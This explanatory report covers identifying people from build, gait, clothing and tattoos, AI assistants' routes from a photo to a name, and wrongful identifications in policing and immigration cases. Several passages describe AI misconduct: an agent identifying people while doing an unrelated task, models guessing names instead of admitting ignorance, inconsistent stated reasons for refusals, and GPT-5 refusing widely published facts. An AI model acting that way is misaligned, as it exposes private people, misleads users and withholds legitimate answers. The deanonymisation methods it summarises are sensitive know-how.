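When clothing is no help, software can still use a person's build. In *AttriBE*, Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 704,999 frames of 2,077 people to measure how much information about various attributes three re-identification networks stored in their embeddings. The final embeddings held more information about body mass index than about gender or the angle of the body to the camera. The networks had not been trained to estimate body mass index or gender, but learned both as a by-product of telling people apart. An organisation that deletes its footage but keeps the embeddings therefore still holds information about people's bodies.

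### Language models and written descriptions

Vision-language models, the kind of AI behind assistants that read images, can also judge whether two pictures show the same person. Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary re-identification system to pick the five closest candidates. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model they had trained further for the task, then compared the search picture with each candidate, explained its reasoning and answered yes or no. The extra training made little difference on Market-1501, where the model scored 96.3% without it, so the system that chose the five candidates presumably accounts for most of that score. On CUHK03, a harder benchmark, the training raised the score from 85.6% to 87.7%.

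Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from Google, did worse in the same role, scoring 77.6% on CUHK03. In one example, it treated the colour of a bicycle as evidence of who was riding it. Current models may well avoid that mistake, but an assistant comparing two photographs can easily give too much weight to contextual clues such as a bicycle.

Zhang and colleagues also found that random pairs of pictures make poor training data, because 99.83% of the pairs show two different people. A model they trained on such pairs labelled every pair as two different people, which would almost always be right but would never find anyone.

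The explanations give the model's stated reasons, which may differ from what it relied on. In one example, two people wore nearly identical loose shirts and light trousers, and the trained model correctly rejected the match, citing that one looked like an Asian woman and the other like an Asian man. The user had asked only whether the pictures showed the same person, but the model inferred sex and ethnicity to answer.

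Software can also search footage from a written description, which a witness could give without having a photograph. A network trained on captioned images turns both the text and the footage into embeddings. The software then computes the cosine similarity between, for example, "heavily built man in a brown work jacket" and each person in the footage, just as it would with a photograph. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2025 on searching in several languages, on searching through a chat, and on a model that asks the user questions to refine the search.

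In *FusionAgent* (2026), a language model selects which of its separate models for faces, gait and body shape to run for each person. An assistant with access to such tools would not need to be good at comparing bodies itself.

### Recognising a walk

Gait recognition software takes a short video of someone walking and extracts either the outline of the body or the positions of the joints in each frame. It then condenses the sequence into an embedding and compares it with others, as before. A single photograph doesn't show movement, so an assistant given one picture of the man can describe his posture but cannot recognise him by his gait.

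According to *DPAGait* (2026), one large test collection, GREW, contains 128,000 sequences of 26,000 people filmed in everyday conditions. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports that software comparing people's walks ranked the right person first in 81.0% of searches on GREW.

Gait recognition depends heavily on conditions. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor collection of 1,050 people, the method in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) scored 91.1% in normal conditions, 87.2% when people carried a bag, 64.0% when they changed clothes and 28.2% at night. Gait recognition only partly avoids the problem of changed clothing, because a long coat hides the legs and alters the person's outline.

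It is also unclear how much of this accuracy comes from movement. *MHRGait* (2026) uses only body pose and scores 67.8% on SUSTech1K, a large improvement on earlier pose-based methods. The vocabulary-guided method reaches 86.3% over all conditions. Much of the difference probably comes from build and appearance, which a reconstructed pose mostly leaves out, so the walk itself may contribute less than the name "gait recognition" suggests.

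### BRIAR and recognition at long range

The largest public test of these methods together comes from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) programme began in November 2021. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) describes the aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones. Intended uses include counterterrorism, border security and the protection of military forces. Seven full teams and two partial ones took part in the first phase, according to *Biometric Recognition*, a set of slides by Liu, the leader of the FarSight project. The two that reached the third phase were Michigan State University, which built FarSight, and a company called Systems & Technology Research.

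The researchers took high-quality photographs and video of volunteers indoors from many angles, which became the gallery. They also filmed the same people outdoors, from up to a kilometre away and from steep angles, often in different clothes. Pal and colleagues, who used the same data, state that its subjects gave informed consent, unlike the prisoners in NIST's tattoo tests. The collection has kept growing, and CVF's *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* (2026) lists a paper describing six rounds of data collection.

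The most relevant results come from footage in which the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. Liu and colleagues used long-range and high-angle video to search galleries of about 880 people. The middle column of the table shows how often the right person was among the first 20 results, which would happen about 2% of the time by chance. The last column comes from an open-set search, with a threshold that let 1% of searches for people outside the gallery wrongly return a match.

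| What the software compared | Right person in the first 20 | People in the gallery whom the open-set search missed |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| All three | 91.0% | 69.3% |

Gait did much better than the face here, and gait recognition has improved quickly. The team's previous system, using gait, ranked the right person in the top 20 only 48.6% of the time. Even the unusable faces carried some information, so the result in the last row still depends partly on the face.

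The system is good at producing a shortlist in a closed-set search, but in the open-set search it missed more than two-thirds of the people it should have found. Where faces were visible, it missed 44.9%.

If a camera with this system watched 10,000 passers-by, 10 of whom were in the gallery, and the error rates stayed the same, it would find about three of the ten. It would also wrongly report about 100 other people, so only about 3% of its alerts would be correct.

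NIST has also tested FarSight. With one frontal photograph per person in the gallery, FarSight missed 32% of people at the same 1% threshold, while the better of two commercial systems missed 53%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a test of face recognition in video, so it is weak evidence about build or gait, even though Biometric Update's *Whole-body biometric recognition*, relaying a report in The Economist, calls it a test of full-body recognition.

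Liu told The Economist that performance drops considerably if the camera is very high, if warm weather makes the air more turbulent, or if the person is more than a kilometre away. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that identifying people from the air is very hard even for humans. *GaitFace* (2026) found that even in a test at up to 100 metres, gait software struggled with new viewpoints, changed clothing and carried objects.

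### Veritone's Track

The US company Veritone already sells police a tool called Track, which searches recorded video for people by their appearance. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an operator specifies body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. Track finds people who fit, and can then assemble a timeline that follows one person across places and cameras. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or residents' doorbells and phones.

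Veritone's Track had 400 customers in May 2025, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had been using it in criminal investigations since August 2024. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the company built Track to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Some US cities and states restrict police use of face recognition, and Track also works when a face is hidden or out of view. At the time it ran only on recorded video, but Steelberg said it would run on live video in less than a year.

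The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) learned of Track from the magazine's reporter. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst there, called it "a potentially authoritarian technology" and said it was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people on a large scale. His colleague Nathan Wessler, a lawyer, objected that police could now search video that had not interested them before, because Track, unlike face recognition, doesn't need a clear view of a face. If someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, he said, following them across many cameras would be "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

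Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, responded to this criticism by calling Track a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos faster, and said it was not a general surveillance tool. The company also says that Track uses no biometrics and doesn't rely on personally identifiable information, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. Steelberg said he hoped "we're exonerating people as much as we're helping police" to catch criminals.

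The claim about biometrics is hard to accept in full, because body size is a physical trait, unlike boots or a backpack. A Veritone spokesperson also told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although operators cannot search by it. The claim about personal information describes what the operator types in more than what the software produces. A record of where one person went all day can be very revealing even without a name.

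Track could help clear a suspect. If the man in the work jacket is accused of a theft at noon, and a continuous series of clips shows him across town from 11:50 to 12:10, he has an alibi. But Track could also wrongly place him at the scene if it confused him with another man in a brown jacket. Steelberg said that several current cases included evidence from Track but that he couldn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether it has more often cleared suspects or wrongly implicated them.

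MIT Technology Review gives no error rates for Track, so the public benchmarks are the nearest guide to its accuracy. They support Wessler's comparison for a person who keeps the same outfit, at least among a few hundred people. They support it less well for someone who changes coats, or in a city where thousands of people wear similar ones. The ACLU's wider objection doesn't depend on high accuracy, because a tool that often follows the wrong person still leads police to examine the movements of people they had no reason to suspect.

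### Matching a pair of jeans

FBI examiners have also used clothing as evidence by comparing jeans in surveillance pictures with a suspect's jeans. Denim puckers along its seams, and wear turns the ridges into a row of light and dark bands, like a barcode. The examiners treated this pattern as a way to identify a particular pair.

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested whether jeans seams can identify a person in *Assessing the Reliability of a Clothing-Based Forensic Identification* (PNAS, 2020). They photographed the seams of many pairs of jeans and measured how similar the patterns were. Pictures of the same seam could look quite different, partly because cloth stretches and folds differently each time, and seams from different pairs could look alike. They concluded that the technique had serious limitations.

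This was easier than what Track does, because the examiner already has a suspect and a garment and makes a single comparison. Even a correct match would show only that the same jeans were in both places, and different people could have worn them.

### From the same person to a name

These methods produce a name only if someone has already attached one to a picture in the gallery. In an example from Liu's slides, the language model in *FusionAgent* runs a face model and a body model, gets matching results and outputs "ccvid_2", a label for one person in a test dataset. BRIAR's system could return a name because its researchers had recorded each volunteer beforehand. Millions of people have captioned photographs of their faces online, but hardly anyone has a named recording of their walk on file.

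Following someone from clip to clip makes it easier to find out their name. One clip of the man in the work jacket might show his name badge, another his car's number plate, and a third the front door he opens with his own key. If he turns towards a camera, anyone with face recognition can also search for his face. Veritone sells face recognition too, as a separate product.

A name found like this can be wrong if any of the matches that led to it was wrong. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time when it picks up the man on a new camera, and its errors are independent. After ten cameras, the chance that it is still following the same man and has never lost him is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the trail may end at the front door of a stranger who walked past him in a similar jacket.

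## How an assistant gets from a photo to a name

Tattoo matchers and re-identification software compare a picture with an existing gallery. A user who uploads one photograph of the man in the work jacket has no gallery, but an assistant may still find a name. It can recall someone from its training data, read a name in the image, reason from traits and contextual clues, or search the web with those clues. The table shows roughly whom each route can identify.

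| Route | Celebrity | Local figure | Private person | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | Often | Seldom | Almost never | Naming whoever usually appears in such a picture |
| Reading text | If a name is visible | If a name is visible | If a name is visible | Taking someone else's name for the wearer's |
| Reasoning from clues | Often | Sometimes, from a public role | Seldom gets past a group of people | Relying on one striking clue |
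| Searching the web | Nearly always | Often | Sometimes, if a public page mentions them | Finding another person who fits |

An assistant can combine several methods to identify someone. For example, it might read the logo on a man's jacket, look up the firm and find his picture on its staff page.

### Recalling a much-photographed person

Assistants learn from huge numbers of pictures with text beside them. When one name appears next to thousands of pictures of the same person, the model learns to associate the name with that person's appearance. It doesn't keep the pictures, so it cannot compare a new photo with them.

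In July 2025, a software developer gave the same four pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. GPT-4.1 and Claude did not name anyone in the pictures. The results for the other four models are below.

| Picture | Gemini | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama in 2008 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
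| The developer himself | No name | No name | No name | No name |
| Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan | Correct | Both names, wrong order | Sheryl Sandberg instead of Chan | Correct |
| Poster for the 2025 *Fantastic Four* film | Correct | Mostly the cast of an earlier film | Mostly the casts of earlier films | The characters' names |

The wrong names came from association. Sandberg, Zuckerberg's former chief operating officer, appears beside him in many photographs but looks nothing like Chan. Llama and Mistral recognised the film series but named actors from older versions. One of Llama's names was the novelist Michael Chabon, presumably a mistake for Michael Chiklis, who acted in the 2005 film.

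Even Gemini's correct answer may not have depended much on the actors' faces. The poster came out after Gemini's training data ended, but the studio had announced the cast a year before. A model that recognised the film could have named the actors from their roles.

None of the models named the developer, although he had used that photograph as his profile picture since 2018 and an image search for his name finds it. Being easy to find online was not enough for the models to recognise him from training. GPT-4.1 and Claude differ because further tests showed that they could name the public figures too.

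Four pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced all six. A later test was also small. Machine Heart's *DeepSeek’s New Image‑Recognition Mode Struggles to Identify Its Own CEO* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's assistant recognised Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, but not Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. Liang has presumably appeared in far fewer captioned pictures.

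A much larger test suggests that recall depends on the whole photograph as well as the face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 132 well-known images of public figures, replaced each face with an artificial one, and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Six models gave the original person's name at least half the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%.

Some of these models could detect that the face had been replaced. Shown only the face, Kimi-K3, a large open model, distinguished the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. But when shown the full versions of those 55 pictures, it classified 63.6% of them as authentic.

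Bao and colleagues treat the original name as an error, which is a little harsh, since the edit covered only the face and left the rest of the body in place. But the result matters for a rule about faces. A model can name a famous person from the body, clothes and setting, so a rule that only stops it from using faces leaves much of its ability to recognize famous people. Relying on these other cues can also lead it to give strangers the wrong names. For example, it might identify four tourists copying the Beatles' walk across Abbey Road as the Beatles.

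### Reading a name in the picture

Text in a photo, such as a name badge, a caption in a screenshot or a number plate, can identify someone who never appeared in the training data. When such text is present, an assistant can therefore identify private people as easily as celebrities.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes a system that skims a person's public posts. For each picture, a model writes a short caption and adds a tag such as "workplace", "vehicle" or "school". It also lists any names, address fragments, brands and model numbers it can see. The system uses these notes to decide which leads to follow. A street number in one picture and a street name in another can together give an address.

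Assistants sometimes misread or overlook text. In the photograph where DeepSeek's assistant recognised Huang, it missed the label on his bottle and mistook the drink for milk.

An assistant can read the text in a photo correctly and still name the wrong person. The name on a fan's football shirt is usually a player's, and a name tattooed on a man's arm is more likely to be his child's than his own. A work jacket may have come from a former employer or a charity shop.

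### Reasoning from traits and clues

Even when a photo shows no name, an assistant can infer facts that narrow the search. Road markings may suggest the country, a jacket may suggest the person's trade, and a crowd with banners may suggest a particular event. Much of this is attribute inference, and researchers have studied it closely because it works on pictures that people consider harmless.

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models inferred people's demographics, location, social class and lifestyle from ordinary images. Several pictures of the same person allow a more detailed profile. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced PAPI, a benchmark for such profiling with thousands of labelled photographs grouped into collections. The pictures need not show the person. According to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*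 (2026), leading models inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from surroundings alone.

Location is especially useful for finding a name. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* reports that when o3, an OpenAI model, could search the web and zoom in, it estimated where photographs of people at private homes were taken with a median error of 1.09 km.

A circle with that radius covers about 3.7 square kilometres and, at 5,000 adults per square kilometre, contains about 19,000 adults. In the imaginary city of 1,000,000 adults, 200 had the man's tattoo. If he was standing outside his home, the location would narrow those 200 to about four, even before considering his build. This is a favourable case, because half of o3's errors were larger than the median and a picture taken on a shopping street is weak evidence of where someone lives.

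In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could connect such clues to one individual. They invented 40 people, each with ten pictures and a written profile. Some tasks asked whether two pictures belonged to the same person. Others required a chain of steps, for example from a face to a place, then to an identity. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model, scored 87.4% overall. A version about one-eighth its size scored 87.1%, so this ability is not limited to the largest models.

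The researchers had planted the links, however, and every puzzle had an answer. In a real photograph, many clues don't help identify anyone. Reasoning usually produces a description that fits a group, such as dock workers in one district with anchor tattoos. It produces a single name mainly when the description fits a public role. A woman wearing a mayor's chain outside a recognisable town hall is probably that town's mayor, and a model trained on text that names the mayor can supply the name. If the town has held an election since the model's training ended, the model may name her predecessor instead.

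Reasoning also fails when one striking clue outweighs everything else. The investigative group Bellingcat found this when it tested how well models identify places, in work republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. One picture showed a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models recognised the Netherlands, but many chose Scheveningen, a different seaside town, because of the wheel. A distinctive tattoo could mislead a model about a person in the same way.

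### Searching the web

A model's recall depends on its training data. With web search, the name only has to be on a page the model can find when the user asks. The model has to turn the picture into a search, read the results and judge whether one fits. It can do this for someone who isn't in its training data, including a person whose first public photograph went online last week.

*ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of tools for such searches: text search, a page reader, tools for zooming in and reading text, and reverse image search, which finds pages with similar pictures. The model could take up to fifteen steps per question. On three sets of questions about pictures, these tools raised a small open model's score from 22.6% to 47.9%.

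Many of those questions were about things such as species and landmarks, so the improvement doesn't measure how often an assistant can correctly name a person. GPT-5's score barely rose, from 50.5% to 51.8%. It refused some questions about who a person was, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

The better evidence about private people comes from text. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini agent with web access 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. The agent inferred a rough profile, such as a likely job, town and interests, then searched professional directories, institutional pages and archived websites for matching people. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

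That is a quarter of the histories, but Ko and colleagues had chosen ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which was less selective, reports 43 verified matches among 1,250 anonymised interviews, or 3.4%, though the researchers had no list of true names to check them against.

A single photograph usually contains fewer clues than a long search history, but one reverse image search may find a captioned copy of the photograph. The developer all six models failed to name would be easy to find this way.

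An agent may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. An assistant might similarly name someone in a photo when the user asked only what was happening in it.

Search favours people who are easy to find online. If twenty adults match the tattoo and build of a man photographed on the street, but only one of them has posted a picture of his arm, the search returns that one. The link to his picture makes the answer look well supported, even though the chance that he is the man in the photo is still one in twenty.

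An assistant can also be wrong about the photograph itself. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots for the location, date and source of ten pictures by news photographers. The chatbots often got these wrong. If an assistant links a picture to the wrong event, it will look for the person among the wrong people.

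Once an assistant has a name, right or wrong, it can search for more information under that name. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the face-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that follows a face match with searches for possible employers, addresses, associates and social media accounts. Those searches would work equally well with a name that came from a tattoo.

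### Declining the face and using the rest

A small pilot in 2026 suggests that an assistant can decline to recognise a face and still work out who someone is. The tester gave Claude Opus 4.6, with web search, one photograph of each of five public figures. The model would not identify anyone from the face, but it reached a name in three cases, once from a man's tattoos and build, once from a political conference, and once from a companion's T-shirt and the event around them. It told the user the name in only one of these cases. The model found no name for the people in the other two photographs, which had few such clues.

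This evidence is thin. The pilot covered one model and had no control group, and the people differed in how famous they were. The tester also gave a detail about each person, such as a profession, so not all the clues came from the pictures. The tattoo case is especially hard to interpret because the model could have recognised the face and still cited the tattoos as its reason. A better test would show the same person with and without the tattoo or the event.

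The model also explained its refusals inconsistently, sometimes citing a policy, sometimes a lack of ability, and in one conversation both. A model has no reliable record of how its developers trained it, so its own explanation is weak evidence of why it refused.

*MMPB* (2025) attributes refusals of this kind mainly to safety training and occasionally to low confidence, for instance when two pictures differ a lot in angle or lighting. This explanation is an opinion, not a measured result. The paper also lists Gemini among the models trained to avoid naming people, although Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named Obama.

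In Sun and colleagues' *MultiPriv*, GPT-5 scored only 46% on the reasoning tasks, largely because it refused almost half of them. When it did answer, it was right 91% of the time. That figure could overstate its ability, since the questions it answered may have been easier, but the low overall score clearly reflects policy as well as skill.

### Why a model guesses

When a model doesn't refuse but can't identify the person in a photo, it can either reply that the person is unknown or make up a plausible name. Training gives it some tendency to make up a name, because a language model produces likely words and the likely reply to "Who is this?" is a name. The captions in its training data probably reinforce this, because people rarely publish a photo with a note that nobody knows who is in it.

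Scoring adds another reason. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that if a wrong answer costs nothing, models and the companies that train them have an incentive to attempt every question. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and an admission of ignorance scores zero. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

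p − c(1 − p)

A guess has a positive expected score when p, its chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model should guess if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is more than 90% sure. For the man in the work jacket, a name picked from the twenty remaining candidates has a 5% chance of being right. On average, that guess gains 0.05 points with no penalty and loses 0.90 points with a one-point penalty.

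Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a large set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore reduce guessing without making these models less knowledgeable.

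Guessing remains common, however. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the questions in October, so these figures don't show that guessing increased after September.

All these rates concern facts in general, and a model may behave differently with photographs. Training to decline questions about faces should make it guess less often, but a vivid tattoo or a familiar setting may make it too confident. In the July 2025 comparison, none of the six models invented a name for the developer. But he asked only about notable people, so they could easily answer that there were none.

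## What happens when the wrong person is named

A wrong name on a user's screen does no harm until someone acts on it, which in the documented cases usually takes several steps. A search or a hunch produces a candidate, and the doubts disappear as people pass the name on. Others then look for evidence that fits, and the accusation spreads or the police act on it. The best-documented cases come from policing and immigration, because officials leave forms and court papers, while a private chat with an assistant usually leaves no public record.

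Officials can put an innocent person in prison by naming the wrong man, or by identifying a man correctly but being wrong about what his tattoo means. The second mistake is a failure of attribute inference.

### A match that did not fit the description

In February 2025, a woman told New York police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her inside a Manhattan building. He was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, according to The New York Times (2025). A detective sent surveillance video to the unit that normally runs face-recognition searches, but it found no match. A few hours later, the same detective recorded a possible match to a man named Trevis Williams. The Legal Aid Society (2025), in a letter, traced this result to a different unit, in the department's Intelligence Division.

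Williams and the culprit were both Black men with braids, a thick beard and a moustache. But the wanted man was "eight inches shorter than me and 70 pounds lighter", Williams said in an interview with Cranmore (2025), in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. The victim had estimated the man's weight at about 160 pounds, and Williams weighed 230, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Facial recognition software leads to wrong man arrested for flashing* (2025). Police still arrested Williams in April, and he spent more than two days in jail. AI Incident Database's *Trevis Williams* reports that he was charged despite phone data that pointed to his innocence, and that the case was later dismissed.

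The police had reason to doubt the match from the start, because one unit had found nothing and the other had offered only a possible match. To confirm it, they asked a witness whether Williams was the person she had seen, in what the Legal Aid Society calls an unduly suggestive identification procedure. But the software had picked Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, so any witness was likely to find him familiar. Searching for an anchor tattoo and then treating the anchor as confirmation is the same mistake. Height and weight offered an independent check because the face search hadn't used them.

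Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much that check should change the probability that Williams is the culprit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a witness would describe a man of 6 feet 2 as about 5 feet 6 once in 100 times, and would describe 1 in 10 of the other possible culprits that way. The description is then ten times less likely if Williams is the culprit than if somebody else is. If the face match alone had made him 50% likely to be the man, the height would reduce that to about 9%. If it had made him 90% likely, the height would reduce that to about 47%. The weight should lower these figures further, though not by another factor of ten, because a witness who badly underestimates a man's height will probably underestimate his weight too.

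A clear mismatch in one trait can nearly eliminate a candidate, which is why Bertillon valued his measurements. A match is much weaker evidence, because thousands of men in the same city may fit equally well.

How much a mismatch counts depends on how easily the trait could have changed or been misjudged:

| What does not fit | Weight against the match | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
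| Adult height, by several inches | Strong | A poor estimate, thick soles or a tilted camera |
| Build | Strong within days, weaker after a year | A bulky coat, or weight gained or lost |
| The candidate lacks a tattoo visible in the picture | Strong | Removal, make-up or a temporary design |
| The candidate has a tattoo missing from the picture | Strong only if the tattoo is older than the picture | A newer tattoo |
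| Clothing | Almost none | A change of clothes |

Checks like these need a candidate, so they work best for verification. If a user thinks the man in the work jacket is his cousin Daniel, but Daniel has no forearm tattoos, the user can rule Daniel out without learning who the man is.

### Tattoos on a points form

On 15 March 2025, the United States flew 238 Venezuelans and 23 Salvadorans to CECOT, a prison in El Salvador. The government accused many of the Venezuelans of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. It removed them under the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century wartime law, without first giving them a chance to contest the accusation.

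The attorney general had issued instructions the day before. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) includes a form on which an officer adds up points for evidence of membership. The table shows the main entries.

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| A conviction for gang-related activity | 10 |
| Admitting membership to an officer | 10 |
| Committing crimes with other members | 6 |
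| Court records that identify the person as a member | 5 |
| Tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty" to the gang | 4 |
| Insignia, logos or dress known to show allegiance | 4 |
| Police or intelligence reports that identify the person as a member | 4 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Eight points were enough to validate someone as a member, and a tattoo and a piece of clothing could together reach that score. If all the points came from symbols or from the people someone associated with, however, the officer had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers before deciding. The same rule applied to scores of six or seven. With five or fewer, the officer was not to validate the person for the time being. A supervisor had to approve every decision, but the accused person had no right to a hearing or an appeal.

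The safeguard is weaker than it looks, because officers can score related evidence separately. Suppose one officer reads a tattoo as a gang sign and writes a report calling the man a member. A second officer could then award four points for the tattoo and four for the report. The man would have eight points from two categories, so the extra consultation would no longer apply, even though all eight points rest on one reading of one tattoo. Nothing on the form prevents this, though no published record shows that it has happened.

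The entry for tattoos also awards points for designs that denote membership without listing any, so the officer already has to know the answer to the hardest question, which is what those designs are.

### What the tattoos were supposed to mean

Officials had circulated lists of designs. *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (Sarabia Roman, 2025), a court filing by an ACLU lawyer, includes a Border Patrol sheet from October 2023 among its exhibits. The sheet shows rifles, trains and stars on the shoulders, and describes them as "indicative of possibly being a member or associate". It also says that Chicago Bulls clothing, clocks and roses are typical of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign of membership.

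Other government documents did not make that distinction. According to Hanson (2025), *Declaration of Rebecca Hanson*, a bulletin from Homeland Security's Chicago office treated a Bulls jersey, especially a Michael Jordan one, as an identifier of the gang. Another Homeland Security document has nine pictures for "detecting and identifying" members, including a clock and Jordan's "jumpman" logo. An officer using these documents could give a basketball fan four points for his tattoo and four for his shirt.

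The clock tattoo belongs to Pete Belton, a 44-year-old from Derbyshire, England, and shows the date and time of his daughter's birth. The BBC's *British man's tattoo wrongly linked to Venezuelan gang in US government document* used reverse image searches on the nine pictures and found that several had first appeared on tattoo websites with no obvious link to Venezuela. Belton's came from a Nottingham tattoo artist's 2016 Instagram post. The same photograph is in a September 2024 report by the Texas Department of Public Safety. Neither agency explained where it got the picture.

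Belton had booked a family holiday in Miami and worried that border officers would recognise his arm. The government's mistake was to use his tattoo as a reference picture for the gang, not to misread a symbol on a suspect. Even a perfect match to that picture, whether by an officer or by software, would therefore have revealed nothing about the gang.

### Andry Hernández's crowns

Andry Hernández, a Venezuelan make-up artist, has a crown tattooed on each wrist, one with the word "mom" and the other with "dad". His home town, Capacho Nuevo, is known for its Three Kings festival, whose symbol is a golden crown. He had taken part in the festival since he was seven. In August 2024 he came to the US border for an appointment and asked for asylum, saying he faced persecution over his politics and sexual orientation.

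In detention, an employee of CoreCivic, a private prison company, assessed Hernández on a different form from the attorney general's. According to the BBC's *Venezuelan deported from US using gang 'points system', lawyers say*, ten points classified a detainee as a gang member and nine or fewer as a suspect, so it seems no score would clear anyone. Hernández got five points for his tattoos. The officer wrote that the crown "has been found to be an identifier" for a member of Tren de Aragua. The note does not mention the words beside the crowns or any other meaning a crown might have.

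Three months later, while his asylum case was still pending, the government sent Hernández to CECOT. One of his lawyers said the CoreCivic form was the only government document linking him to the gang. The form's role in the decision to deport him is unclear because the government has refused to share its intelligence. Hernández has since been freed, and told the Milwaukee station TMJ4 that the tattoos are a tribute to his parents. He also says a former Milwaukee police sergeant contributed to his deportation.

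Other men told similar stories. A tattoo artist known in court as J.G.G. swore that his tattoos were the "sole reason" the immigration agency gave for calling him a gang member. He got the tattoos to cover an old one of a monkey, according to Hyperallergic's *Venezuelan Migrants Allegedly Labeled as Gang Members Based on Tattoos*.

The governor of Texas announced the arrest of four "vicious" members of the gang and said officers had confirmed their membership through interviews, tattoos and social media. Lawyers for one of the four, Salazar-Cuervo, say he has no tattoos, and his jail booking sheet supports this (Texas Tribune, 2025). The governor may have meant that tattoos identified only some of the group, but a reader of his announcement would have thought officers had used tattoos to identify all four.

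### The experts and the government's defence

Two academics who have studied Venezuelan gangs for more than a decade gave sworn statements for the deported men. Rebecca Hanson, a sociologist at the University of Florida, has interviewed more than 200 Venezuelan police officers and dozens of gang members. She wrote that Venezuelan gangs have no history of using tattoos to mark membership, and that US officials seemed to be confusing them with gangs in El Salvador and Honduras, which do. "Real Hasta la Muerte", a phrase on the Border Patrol sheet, is the title of an album by a Puerto Rican rapper who is popular in Venezuela. Andrés Antillano, a criminologist in Caracas, agrees that no symbol identifies the gang. He adds in *Declaracion de Andres Antillano* (2025) that the gang has never had a defined membership or initiation rites.

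Lawyers for one side commissioned both statements, so a reader might discount them a little. But the Border Patrol's own warning about clocks and roses supports part of what Hanson says, and Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who wrote a book about the gang, independently reached the same view.

Hanson accepts that members of the gang may have tattoos, but a particular design is evidence of membership only if it is more common among members than among other Venezuelans. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 of the men whom officers check is a member, and that crowns are four times as common among members as among everyone else, which is a bigger difference than the experts would accept. A man with a crown would then have about a 0.4% chance of being a member.

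The government replied that it had much more evidence than tattoos. Robert Cerna, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), swore that staff had carefully vetted each man, using evidence such as convictions, surveillance, victims' statements and admissions of membership. He wrote that the agency "did not simply rely on" social media posts, photographs of hand gestures or tattoos alone. *Declaration of Robert L. Cerna* (Cerna, 2025) also describes removed men accused of serious crimes, including murder and kidnapping, and several who were subjects of international police notices.

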